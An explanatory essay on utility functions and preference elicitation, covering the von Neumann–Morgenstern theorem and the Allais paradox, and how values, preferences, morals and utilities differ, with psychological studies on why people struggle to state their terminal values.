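# Eliciting a Utility Function: Why "What Do You Value?" Gets Unstable Answers, and How Preferences Are Measured

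## What is a utility function?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, uses these functions to describe what an agent wants and to work out which action serves those wants when the results are uncertain. Elicitation is the process of finding the numbers for a particular agent by turning its answers or choices into a description of its preferences. Economists, medical researchers and computer scientists all attempt this, but few people can state their utility function when asked, and the answers they do give change with the wording and the occasion. These difficulties come partly from human psychology and partly from the nature of utility functions.

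The classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists typically use it to mean a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. In this sense, "A has greater utility than B for Maria" means only that Maria prefers A to B. Her preferences need not be selfish. If she would rather give her money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, the donation gets the higher number.

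### From comparisons to numbers

A utility function is built from a preference relation, which records whether an agent finds one option better than, worse than or as good as another. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A. If A ≼ B holds but B ≼ A does not, the agent strictly prefers B, written A ≺ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B.

Two conditions on this relation matter at the start:

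- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both). The agent can compare every pair.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.

When the set of options is finite, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for an ordinal utility function to exist, meaning a function u with u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B. One such function scores each option by the number of options in the set that it is at least as good as, including itself. If B is at least as good as A, then by transitivity B is at least as good as every option counted for A, so B's score is at least as high. If B is strictly better, its score is higher because it also counts B, which A's score does not. The conditions are necessary because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, so no assignment of numbers can reproduce preferences that have gaps or cycles.

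Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable agent must meet the two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) tests completeness with a comparison between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Someone may find neither better and still refuse to call them equal. Many philosophers think this is rational, because rationality constrains the judgments people hold but doesn't require them to have a judgment on everything. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without breaking the other conditions, transitivity in particular.

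The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent holds A and has A ≼ B and B ≼ C, but strictly prefers A to C. The agent is willing to trade A for B, then B for C, and then to give up C and pay a small sum to get A back. Each trade fits the agent's preferences, but the agent ends up with A again and less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle. The philosopher Larry Temkin disputes that transitivity always holds. A buyer might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, and preferences formed on different grounds need not be transitive. John Broome answers that a fully described car does not become more or less desirable because of the car it is compared with. If the context does change what the buyer is getting, the description of the option should include that change.

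### Adding lotteries

An ordinal utility function records only the order of preferences, which is not enough for choices under uncertainty. Suppose a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most prefers being dry without an umbrella, then being dry with one, then being wet, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she will be dry and carrying it whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Utilities of 8, 4 and 2 preserve the order of the outcomes, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Utilities used for choices under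 uncertainty must therefore also measure how far apart the outcomes are.

That information comes from preferences over lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. A researcher offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and varies the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at a chance of 0.6, Bangkok has a utility of 0.6 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If it happened at a very small chance, Bangkok would be barely better than Amsterdam to the traveller. Researchers call this procedure a standard gamble.

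The idea of measuring value through bets goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey mainly wanted to measure degrees of belief, but choices depend on both beliefs and desires. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs how he separated the two. The experimenter first finds a proposition P whose truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself, then picks two prospects the agent values differently, such as sun and snow. If the agent is indifferent between "sun if P, snow if not" and "snow if P, sun if not", they must think P is exactly as likely as not, so the experimenter learns this probability without asking for it.

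We can then build the scale by repeated halving. We assign 1 to the better of two prospects and 0 to the worse. A prospect that the agent finds exactly as good as an even bet between them gets 0.5, one exactly as good as an even bet between that prospect and the worse one gets 0.25, and so on until the scale is fine enough. We can then use these utilities to calculate the agent's degrees of belief. If the agent is indifferent between a sure prospect Z and the bet "X if P, Y if not", where X and Y differ in value, then the agent's degree of belief in P is (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y)).

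Ramsey took this indirect route because he doubted that people can tell by introspection how strongly they believe something. He observed that the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with practically no feeling. He therefore accepted what an agent chooses or would choose as evidence, but not direct reports of degree. As Bradley points out, this method still allows introspection, because judging what one would choose in an imagined case is itself introspective.

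### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ramsey only sketched his proof, and his method presupposed that people choose what has the best expected consequences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked with lotteries whose probabilities are given, and identified conditions on preference under which an agent's choices look like the maximising of expected utility. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. The axioms are these:

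- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the worse and the better option is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≼ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

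The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery M to lottery L exactly when M's expected utility is at least as high as L's. In symbols, L ≼ M if and only if EU(L) ≤ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) and pᵢ is the probability that L yields prize xᵢ.

The traveller's choices illustrate the proof. The best outcome, Cardiff, has a utility of 1, and the worst, Amsterdam, has a utility of 0. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. Suppose a lottery offers a 0.5 chance of Cardiff, 0.2 of Bangkok and 0.3 of Amsterdam. By independence, the traveller is indifferent to swapping the Bangkok prize for its equivalent, a 0.6 chance of Cardiff and a 0.4 chance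 of Amsterdam. The swap leaves a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with a 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62 chance of Cardiff. (This step assumes that the traveller cares about the final probabilities and not about the number of draws.) Any lottery reduces in the same way to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and a higher chance is better. So the traveller should take this lottery over Bangkok for certain, because its expected utility is 0.62 and Bangkok's utility is 0.6.

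Continuity and independence both have critics. Many people feel that no risk of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, and that preference would violate continuity. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny risk of being killed by a car.

Independence faces a harder case, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a version with one hundred numbered tickets, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. No utility function on sums of money fits both answers, because the first requires 0.34u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0)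 and the second requires it to be smaller. A defender of independence can reply that winning nothing after passing up a certain $2,400 is a worse outcome than just winning nothing, and that there is no violation once the outcomes are described this way. But if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever an axiom fails, no pattern of choice can count as evidence against the theory or as a failure to meet its standard.

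### What the numbers mean

The traveller's utilities are 1 for Cardiff, 0.6 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam. Multiplying each by 20 and adding 10 gives 30, 22 and 10. Both sets describe the same agent, because they rank all lotteries the same way. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences over lotteries, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and every function that represents them in terms of expected utility has this form. Mathematicians say that u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they have different zeros and different-sized degrees but describe the same temperatures.

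Changing the scale preserves the ratios of differences between utilities, but not the ratios of the utilities themselves. The step from Bangkok to Cardiff is two thirds of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok on both scales (0.4/0.6 and 8/12). Cardiff's number, however, is about 1.67 times Bangkok's on the first scale and about 1.36 times on the second, so "Cardiff is worth 1.67 times as much to me as Bangkok" does not describe anything in the traveller's preferences. The zero also does not mark a point where good turns into bad.

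Utilities also can't be compared between people without further assumptions. Two travellers may give identical answers about every lottery even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. When a respondent is asked directly and rates an outcome "8 out of 10", the questioner therefore learns little without knowing which outcomes sit at 0 and 10, and whether the gaps between ratings match the gambles the respondent would accept.

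### Representing and reporting

The theorem shows that a coherent agent can be represented by a utility function, but not that the agent has the function stored anywhere, consults it, or could write it down. Similarly, a thrown ball follows a parabola without containing the equation. Some arguments in decision theory need a further premise, the "Reality Condition", that an agent who can be represented as having certain beliefs and utilities really has them. Philosophers dispute this premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on expected utility reports critics' objection that an agent who can be described as maximising expected utility can also be described as having beliefs that break the laws of probability and maximising something else. The agent's choices alone do not show which description is true. Ramsey seems to have moved towards a similar view about belief. His 1929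 note *Probability and Partial Belief* gave up his earlier essay's psychological reading of subjective probability and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

So a coherent person may be unable to answer the question "what is your utility function?", much as a fluent speaker may be unable to state the grammar of her language. For an incoherent person, there is no answer to find. If she consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then u(A) would have to exceed u(B), u(B) exceed u(C), and u(C) exceed u(A), which is impossible. An occasional cycle may be mere wavering, and random utility models allow for it by treating choices as utility plus random error. If she cannot rank A against B at all, any two numbers will impose a ranking that she does not have. Her preferences can then at best be described by a set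 of utility functions, with A counted as preferred to B only if every function in the set agrees.

The options being compared also need to be defined carefully. A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it values for what it leads to. In decision theory, agents have non-instrumental preferences over outcomes, and acts matter for the outcomes they may bring. Ordinary questions seldom separate the two kinds of value. Someone who ranks a higher salary above a shorter commute is partly predicting what the money will buy. If that prediction changed, her ranking could reverse even though her terminal values stayed the same.

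Evidence about preferences comes in two broad kinds. A stated preference is what an agent says it prefers when the answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a choice whose consequences the agent faces. Both are usable only to the extent that equivalent ways of asking produce the same order, a requirement psychologists call procedure invariance. The two kinds of evidence also fit different ideas of what a preference is. Most philosophers take it to be a judgment that explains choice, while economists in the revealed-preference tradition identify it with the choice or the disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on decision theory, completeness holds automatically on the economists' view, provided that the agent must always choose something. A researcher who makes people pick one of two options will therefore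 always get a full set of comparisons, even between things the respondent has never managed to rank.

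## Do questions about values, preferences, morals and utility ask for the same thing?

"What do you value?", "What do you prefer?", "What is your moral system?" and "What is your utility function?" are different questions. Someone can answer all four truthfully without any answer following from the other three, though people often use them interchangeably to ask what matters to a person.

Take a nurse with two job offers. A hospice offers work she finds more worthwhile, but it pays £6,000 a year less than a private clinic and needs her most weekends. The hospice job will also end within the year if the hospice loses its main grant, and she puts the chance of its keeping the grant at 0.6. The clinic job is permanent and leaves her weekends free. She gives these answers:

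- She values helping people most, then time with her family, then money.
- Between the two offers as they stand, she prefers the clinic.
- She believes that everyone should keep promises and tell the truth, and that no nurse should abandon a patient.
- Her utilities are 1 for a hospice job that lasts, 0.7 for the clinic job and 0 for a hospice job that ends within the year.

| Question | What an answer describes | A complete answer | What would make it false | What it leaves open |
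|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do you value? | Goals that matter to her across situations | An ordered list | A goal near the top hardly ever affects her decisions | How much of one goal she would give up for another |
| What do you prefer? | Comparisons between particular options | A ranking of all the options, everything considered | She would knowingly take the other option | Her reasons, and the strength of the preference |
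| What is your moral system? | What she thinks people may and may not do | Principles that sort the acts open to anyone into right and wrong | She does not hold the principles, or they are mistaken | Which of the permitted acts to choose |
| What is your utility function? | How she compares outcomes, including gambles over them | A number for every outcome, on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit | She would refuse a gamble that the numbers favour | Her beliefs, her reasons and how pleasant the outcome would be |

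### Values

Psychologists usually study values with rankings or ratings. In his 1973 book *The Nature of Human Values*, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach presented a survey with two lists of eighteen values. Respondents rank each list by importance as guiding principles in their lives. The "terminal" list contains end-states such as family security and a comfortable life, and the "instrumental" list contains ways of behaving such as honesty and ambition. These labels only roughly match the decision theorist's use of the same words. The nurse may value honesty for its own sake, and a comfortable life partly for what it would do for her children.

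In *Value Priorities and Behavior* (1996), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz has respondents rate 56 values from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). He then averages the ratings of related values to score ten broader types, such as benevolence, power and security.

Neither survey yields exchange rates, meaning how much of one good a person would give up for a unit of another. If the nurse could be sure of the hospice's grant, the hospice would be one step better than the clinic for helping people, while the clinic would be one step better for family time and one step better for money. If those steps are worth 6, 3 and 1 points to her, the hospice wins by 6 to 4. A colleague for whom the same steps are worth 4, 3 and 2 points would take the clinic, by 5 to 4. Both women rank helping people first, family second and money third. Their shared ranking would determine the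 choice only if one job were at least as good on every value, or if they refused to trade any amount of a higher value for any amount of a lower one. Few people refuse all such trades, because they would have to give up every weekend for the slightest improvement in care.

Schwartz likewise holds that trade-offs among competing values guide what people do, and Schwartz (2022) adds that values rarely become conscious until a decision sets them against each other. In one experiment, he and two colleagues had ninety students rate their values and then divide money with an anonymous member of their group. The cooperative choice was to take 2.5 shekels and give 2, and the alternatives were to take 2.5 and give nothing or to take 3 and give 1. Cooperation correlated positively with benevolence values (0.38) and negatively with power values (−0.37). The six value types the researchers expected to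 matter explained 28% of the variance in the choice, which Schwartz considers respectable for a single act. Value ratings therefore do carry information about choices, but most of the variation remained unexplained, even in a game designed to bring out people's motives.

A values answer is also hard to disprove. If the nurse takes the clinic job, helping people may still be her highest value, because some set of exchange rates between her values fits both the ranking and the choice. Her choice doesn't establish her ranking either, since a nurse who ranked money first might take the same job.

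### Preferences

Preferences compare particular options, but people use the word for several kinds of comparison. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four:

- An enjoyment comparison: Jill enjoys x more than y.
- A comparative evaluation: Jill judges x to be better than y. The judgment is partial if it concerns one respect and total if it takes in everything she considers relevant.
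- Favouring: an employer gives some applicants a better chance than others, without necessarily liking them more or thinking them superior.
- A choice ranking: Jill picks x when she knows that she could have either, as when a waiter asks whether she would prefer soup or salad.

The nurse prefers hospice work to clinic work, other things equal, which is a partial evaluation. But the two jobs differ in other ways, and her total evaluation, which counts those differences too, favours the clinic. If an interviewer asks "Which do you prefer?", she could truthfully name either job.

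Hausman argues that economists should use "preferences" to mean total evaluations, because these determine choices unless the agent makes a mistake in carrying them out. Hausman (2011), in *Conclusions*, points out that even the "overall" preferences people ordinarily report are partial. Someone who says "I'd prefer the clinic, but I've promised the hospice" has left the promise out of the preference, and the promise may decide what she does. Angner's *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) objects that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of the kind Hausman wants. That may be right for an economist fitting a model to purchases, but an interviewer has less freedom, because the respondent has to know which considerations to include.

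The obvious way to test whether the nurse's total preference is what she says it is would be to see whether she takes the hospice job when she knows both jobs are open to her. But her choice is good evidence only if the observer also knows what she believes. For example, she might take the clinic job because she wrongly thinks the hospice has filled its post.

A total comparison shows which of the nurse's desires outweighs the others, but she may wish that a different one did. In his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are for things or actions, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to be moved by that craving. In a milder way, the nurse may want a secure income and wish she cared about it less. When she puts money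 last among her values, she may be reporting the desires she endorses. That answer is truthful, but someone who used it to predict which job she would choose would probably be wrong.

### Morals

A moral system sorts acts into those a person may do and those she may not. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) represents a moral system as a function that takes an agent and a set of alternatives and returns the right ones. Such a function need not rank outcomes. The nurse's principles forbid her to lie at an interview or walk out on her present patients, but she can take either job without doing either of these things, so her moral system permits both jobs and leaves the choice to her.

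Her principles also apply to other people. She would criticise any nurse who abandoned a patient, but she doesn't think other nurses should want free weekends because she does. For the same reason, a moral answer can be false in two ways. She may not really hold the principle, or she may hold it sincerely and the principle may be wrong. Nobody would call her preference for free weekends mistaken in the second way, unless she had misjudged what free weekends would be like.

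Some philosophers think the gap between morals and rankings is smaller than it looks. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) argues that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. "Consequentializing" a theory means taking whatever makes an act right or wrong under that theory and building it into the ranking of outcomes. If a theory forbids breaking promises, its counterpart counts a broken promise as a bad feature of the outcome.

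A single ranking of outcomes that everyone shares doesn't always fit ordinary morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that most people think it would be wrong for Abe to break his promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Yet two broken promises are worse than one, so a shared ranking would imply that Abe should break his. Consequentializers usually reply by giving each agent a separate ranking. Abe's ranks breaking his own promise below Bert and Carl breaking theirs, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises.

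Brown argues that this reply abandons the consequentialist idea of a single good that everyone should maximise. That matters less for elicitation, since a utility function belongs to one agent. His example of a "satisficing" theory, which accepts outcomes that are good enough, is a bigger problem. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. If the acts available produce 100, 80 and 120, the 100 is right and the 80 is wrong, because 0.8 × 120 = 96. If we replace the 120 with a 60, the 80 becomes right as well. A ranking would have to place 100 above 80 in the first case and level with it in the second, so no fixed ranking can reproduce these verdicts.

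Even where a theory can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism, the main objection is that the rewriting keeps the theory's verdicts but loses its reasons. Other theories can be rewritten in the same way. On one reading, Kantian ethics holds that an act is right when it shows proper respect for humanity, so utilitarianism can be "Kantianized" by adding that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises happiness. If any theory can be rewritten as a rival in this way, matching verdicts are weak evidence about what someone cares about. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz, 2020) argues that the rewriting also gives up what made consequentialism attractive. Consequentialism appeals because it looks only at outcomes, which removes the distinction between killing and letting die, and the rewritten theory has to restore that distinction.

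Consequentializing still has a practical use. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom the encyclopedia quotes, uses it to apply decision theory to duties when an agent is unsure of the facts. But he needs the moral theory's verdicts before he can rank the outcomes. For the nurse, consequentializing ranks outcomes where she keeps her promises above outcomes where she breaks them. She could keep her promises in either job, so nobody could work out from her morals that she prefers the clinic, let alone that its utility is 0.7.

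### Utility

The nurse's utilities come from gambles, as the representation theorem requires. She would be indifferent between the clinic job for certain and a hospice job with a 0.7 chance of lasting, so the clinic has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where a hospice job that lasts is 1 and one that doesn't is 0. She thinks the real chance is 0.6, so the hospice offer has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and she prefers the clinic. If she learned that the chance was 0.8, she would prefer the hospice, although her utilities would not have changed.

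So an interviewer cannot work out which offer she prefers from her utilities for outcomes alone, because her preference also depends on her beliefs. Her beliefs and her preference together show only that the clinic's utility is above 0.6. A complete set of preferences over gambles with stated chances would determine her utilities, but people usually give far less than that when asked what they prefer. Her utilities also don't show her reasons, since another nurse could assign 1, 0.7 and 0 to the same outcomes because she cared mainly about living near the hospice.

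In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares confusing outcomes with actions to a type error in programming, which occurs when a program uses one type of data where it needs another. In his sketch of an ideal decision-maker, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. For example, a woman whose sister has pneumonia assigns a utility of 1 to "sister lives" and 0 to "sister dies". She believes her sister has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9. Penicillin isn't part of her utility function. Her wish to give it is an instrumental value that depends on her beliefs, and she would lose it if she came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia.

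For Yudkowsky, an outcome includes everything that follows, so "sister lives and the Earth survives" and "sister lives and the Earth is destroyed" are different outcomes, each with its own utility. This is his answer to the objection that saving the sister is conditional too, because the woman wouldn't do it if it caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. The nurse's numbers work the same way, since "a hospice job that lasts" covers the work, the pay and the lost weekends together. She considers a permanent contract only because of what she expects without one.

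Ordinary English doesn't distinguish these types. Yudkowsky points out that the woman would say she "wants" both to save her sister and to give her the drug, although only the first is a terminal value. Similarly, people who argue about banning guns may all want less crime and disagree only about whether a ban would reduce it. If asked "What do you value?", they could give opposite answers even if their terminal values are the same.

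Bentham's older sense of "utility", the pleasure or pain an outcome brings, can also mislead a respondent. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls this experienced utility and distinguishes it from decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions. In the paper's example, a patient with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility despite their very different experienced utility.

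People with normal memories show a gap as well. In a Toronto hospital, researchers asked colonoscopy patients to rate their discomfort every 60 seconds and later to rate the whole procedure. The average of the worst moment and the final moments predicted the later ratings well (a correlation of 0.67). The procedure's length, which averaged 23 minutes and varied widely, had almost no relation to them (0.03). In a follow-up study of 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The added minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before. This group remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other group did.

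The follow-up result concerns ratings, but Kahneman and his co-authors report that people who choose which episode to repeat generally pick the one they remember more favourably, which can expose them to more pain than necessary. They don't conclude that pleasure is all that matters, and they apply their measure only where a separate value judgment makes experience the relevant standard. The nurse might reject that standard for her career. Hospice shifts could be sadder hour by hour than clinic shifts, and she could still give a lasting hospice job the highest utility because of what it does for her patients. If she took "utility" to mean happiness, she would truthfully put the clinic first. If she based that answer on her memory of an earlier hospice placement, she might be judging months of work by the worst night and the last week.

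## Why is it hard to state one's terminal values?

Even if an interviewer avoids these confusions and asks the nurse only what she wants for its own sake, she may be unable to answer well. She may not think of everything she cares about during the interview, and she may be wrong about what motivates her choices. Her values may also not form the short list that the question seems to require.

### Forgotten objectives

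People leave out a lot when they list what they want from a decision. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) found this in three studies. In the first, MBA students, who had all chosen a business school in real life, imagined that they had yet to choose one and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. They then ticked the relevant items on a list of 28 that the researchers had compiled, and noted which of these matched something they had already written. The 62 students who completed the task properly ticked 13.6 items on average, of which 6.0 matched their own lists and 7.6 were new.

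Many of the missing objectives were important. When the students ranked the objectives, 71% had left out at least one of their top five. Pride in their own ideas might have affected these rankings, so in the second study 63 executive MBA students did the ranking a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 79% had left out at least one of their top five, and 35% had left out the most important one.

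The third study followed 28 students who were looking for a summer internship. Although they had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, they left out an average of 7.9 objectives that they later recognised as important, and came up with only 6.8 of those on the researchers' list. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the omitted objectives at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had come up with themselves.

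To check whether a long list prompts people to call everything important, the researchers included an objective that no student had mentioned, "allows me to mentor other employees". Its average rating was only 2.9. Laziness doesn't explain the results well either, because in the first study the students who wrote the shortest lists did not recognise more new items than the others. But the design can't rule out that some objectives became important to a student only when she read them.

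Even experienced executives who get help can leave out most of their company's objectives. Keeney interviewed twelve executives about the objectives of Seagate Software, which its parent firm had assembled from about a dozen companies. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and society, and the executives could revise their lists afterwards. They agreed that the combined list of 39 specific objectives represented what the company wanted, but each executive had named only 14 on average.

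The lists in these studies mixed terminal values with means, such as "helps me make good networking contacts", and the researchers did not separate them because one person's means can be another's end. Still, if people forget half of what matters to them in one familiar decision, they are unlikely to remember everything when asked about their whole lives. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) attributes these omissions to people considering too narrow a range of objectives and not thinking deeply enough within that range. Unaided effort seems to help less than a good prompt. Bond and colleagues got longer lists by supplying category names, or by warning people that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better.

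### Mistaken reasons

A value that comes to mind may not be the one that guides a person's choices. The best-known evidence for this is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. But the stockings were identical, so differences in quality could not explain the choices, and an interviewer who recorded a reason about quality as a value would have been misled.

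In another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and then said how each detail had influenced them. Their reports closely matched the real effects on their judgments of her intelligence (a correlation of 0.94), but did not match at all for how much they liked her (−0.31). Other people, who had never seen the file and guessed how such details would influence them, gave much the same answers.

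Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments with shared theories about what usually causes such judgments, and are right when the theory happens to fit. The experiment's correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because each correlation compares averages for only five details. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the women had some access to their own reasoning.

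People sometimes defend choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice while holding the photograph. In three of fifteen trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the photograph of the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps as they happened, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. This failure to notice the swap is called choice blindness.

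Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions. Their paper survey secretly reversed two of each respondent's answers, and 69% of respondents missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. Some may have had an opinion but trusted the paper over their memories. But their arguments sounded like sincere explanations of a settled view, so an interviewer could not have told from those alone which view a respondent had started with. The swap can also change what people want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, cite studies in which people who had just defended an option they had rejected liked it more, which suggests that some preferences form during the answer.

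People can also hold a judgment firmly without being able to explain it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. In their best-known story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many people who called this wrong gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk of a disabled child, and kept their verdict after they ran out of reasons. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that people come up with reasons afterwards.

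In 2015, Edward Royzman and his colleagues argued that most of these people did have reasons. Many did not believe that nobody in the story would be hurt, and others thought that incest is wrong in itself, which the earlier researchers had not counted as a reason. Once Royzman's team allowed for both, very few people still looked dumbfounded. If Royzman's team is right, the interviewers rejected people's reasons and then wrongly concluded that they had none. On Haidt's interpretation, people can care about something without being able to say why. Either way, someone who runs out of acceptable reasons may still hold the value.

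Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can still reliably report what they are attending to, either by thinking aloud during a task or by answering a specific question immediately afterwards. In one card-sorting experiment they describe, people stated a rule before placing each card, and all but 11 of 34,408 placements matched what they had said. Reports become unreliable when people are asked about something they never attended to, such as how they would have acted in other circumstances, or are asked to generalise over many occasions. They then have to infer an answer, and Ericsson and Simon think most of the failures Nisbett and Wilson collected are of this kind. They also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a report is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits.

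Newer evidence supports this more hopeful view. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. They then asked participants how much weight they had given each attribute, and compared the answers with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned more for accurate answers, did worse at reporting that person's weights, which suggests that people were not just inferring their values from their own behaviour. When 147 decision researchers were asked to predict the average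 correlation for the homes, their estimate was much lower, at 0.44.

However, these conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers supplied the attributes, so nobody had to remember them, and told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, although the correlations stayed high (0.75 and 0.82) when those participants were excluded. Accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate. The weights also don't show why someone wanted a large home. To state a terminal value, a person has to give that further reason and generalise over years of decisions, which is where Ericsson and Simon expect people to start inferring.

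### Where the "why?" questions end

Even a nurse with a perfect memory and full insight into herself might not be able to state her terminal values briefly. An interviewer could ask "why?" about each thing she wants until she has no further reason to give. She wants free weekends to be with her children, and she wants to be with them because she loves them. Aristotle argued that such chains of reasons must end somewhere, or wanting anything would be pointless. But they needn't all end in the same place. Her reasons for nursing may end with her patients' comfort, and her reasons for gardening may end with the garden itself. She may also value honesty both for itself and as a way to earn her patients' trust.

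Yudkowsky argues that human values are many and that no short formula captures them. His 2007 essay "Thou Art Godshatter" gives an evolutionary reason. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people evolved many separate drives rather than the single goal of spreading genes. Curiosity, affection, and a taste for food and beauty each helped spread genes in their own way, and people now pursue these things for their own sake, even when doing so does nothing to spread their genes. Since the drives arose separately, we shouldn't expect one principle to generate them all. In this sense values are not compressible, because a summary much shorter than the full description would get some outcomes wrong.

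In "Value Is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky adds that leaving out one value can ruin an outcome that satisfies the rest. If the people of the future kept every human value except the dislike of boredom, they might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. He thinks most of what we would want from the future would then be missing. Few people would think to list "not repeating the same moment forever" among their values, because ordinary life never offers them that option.

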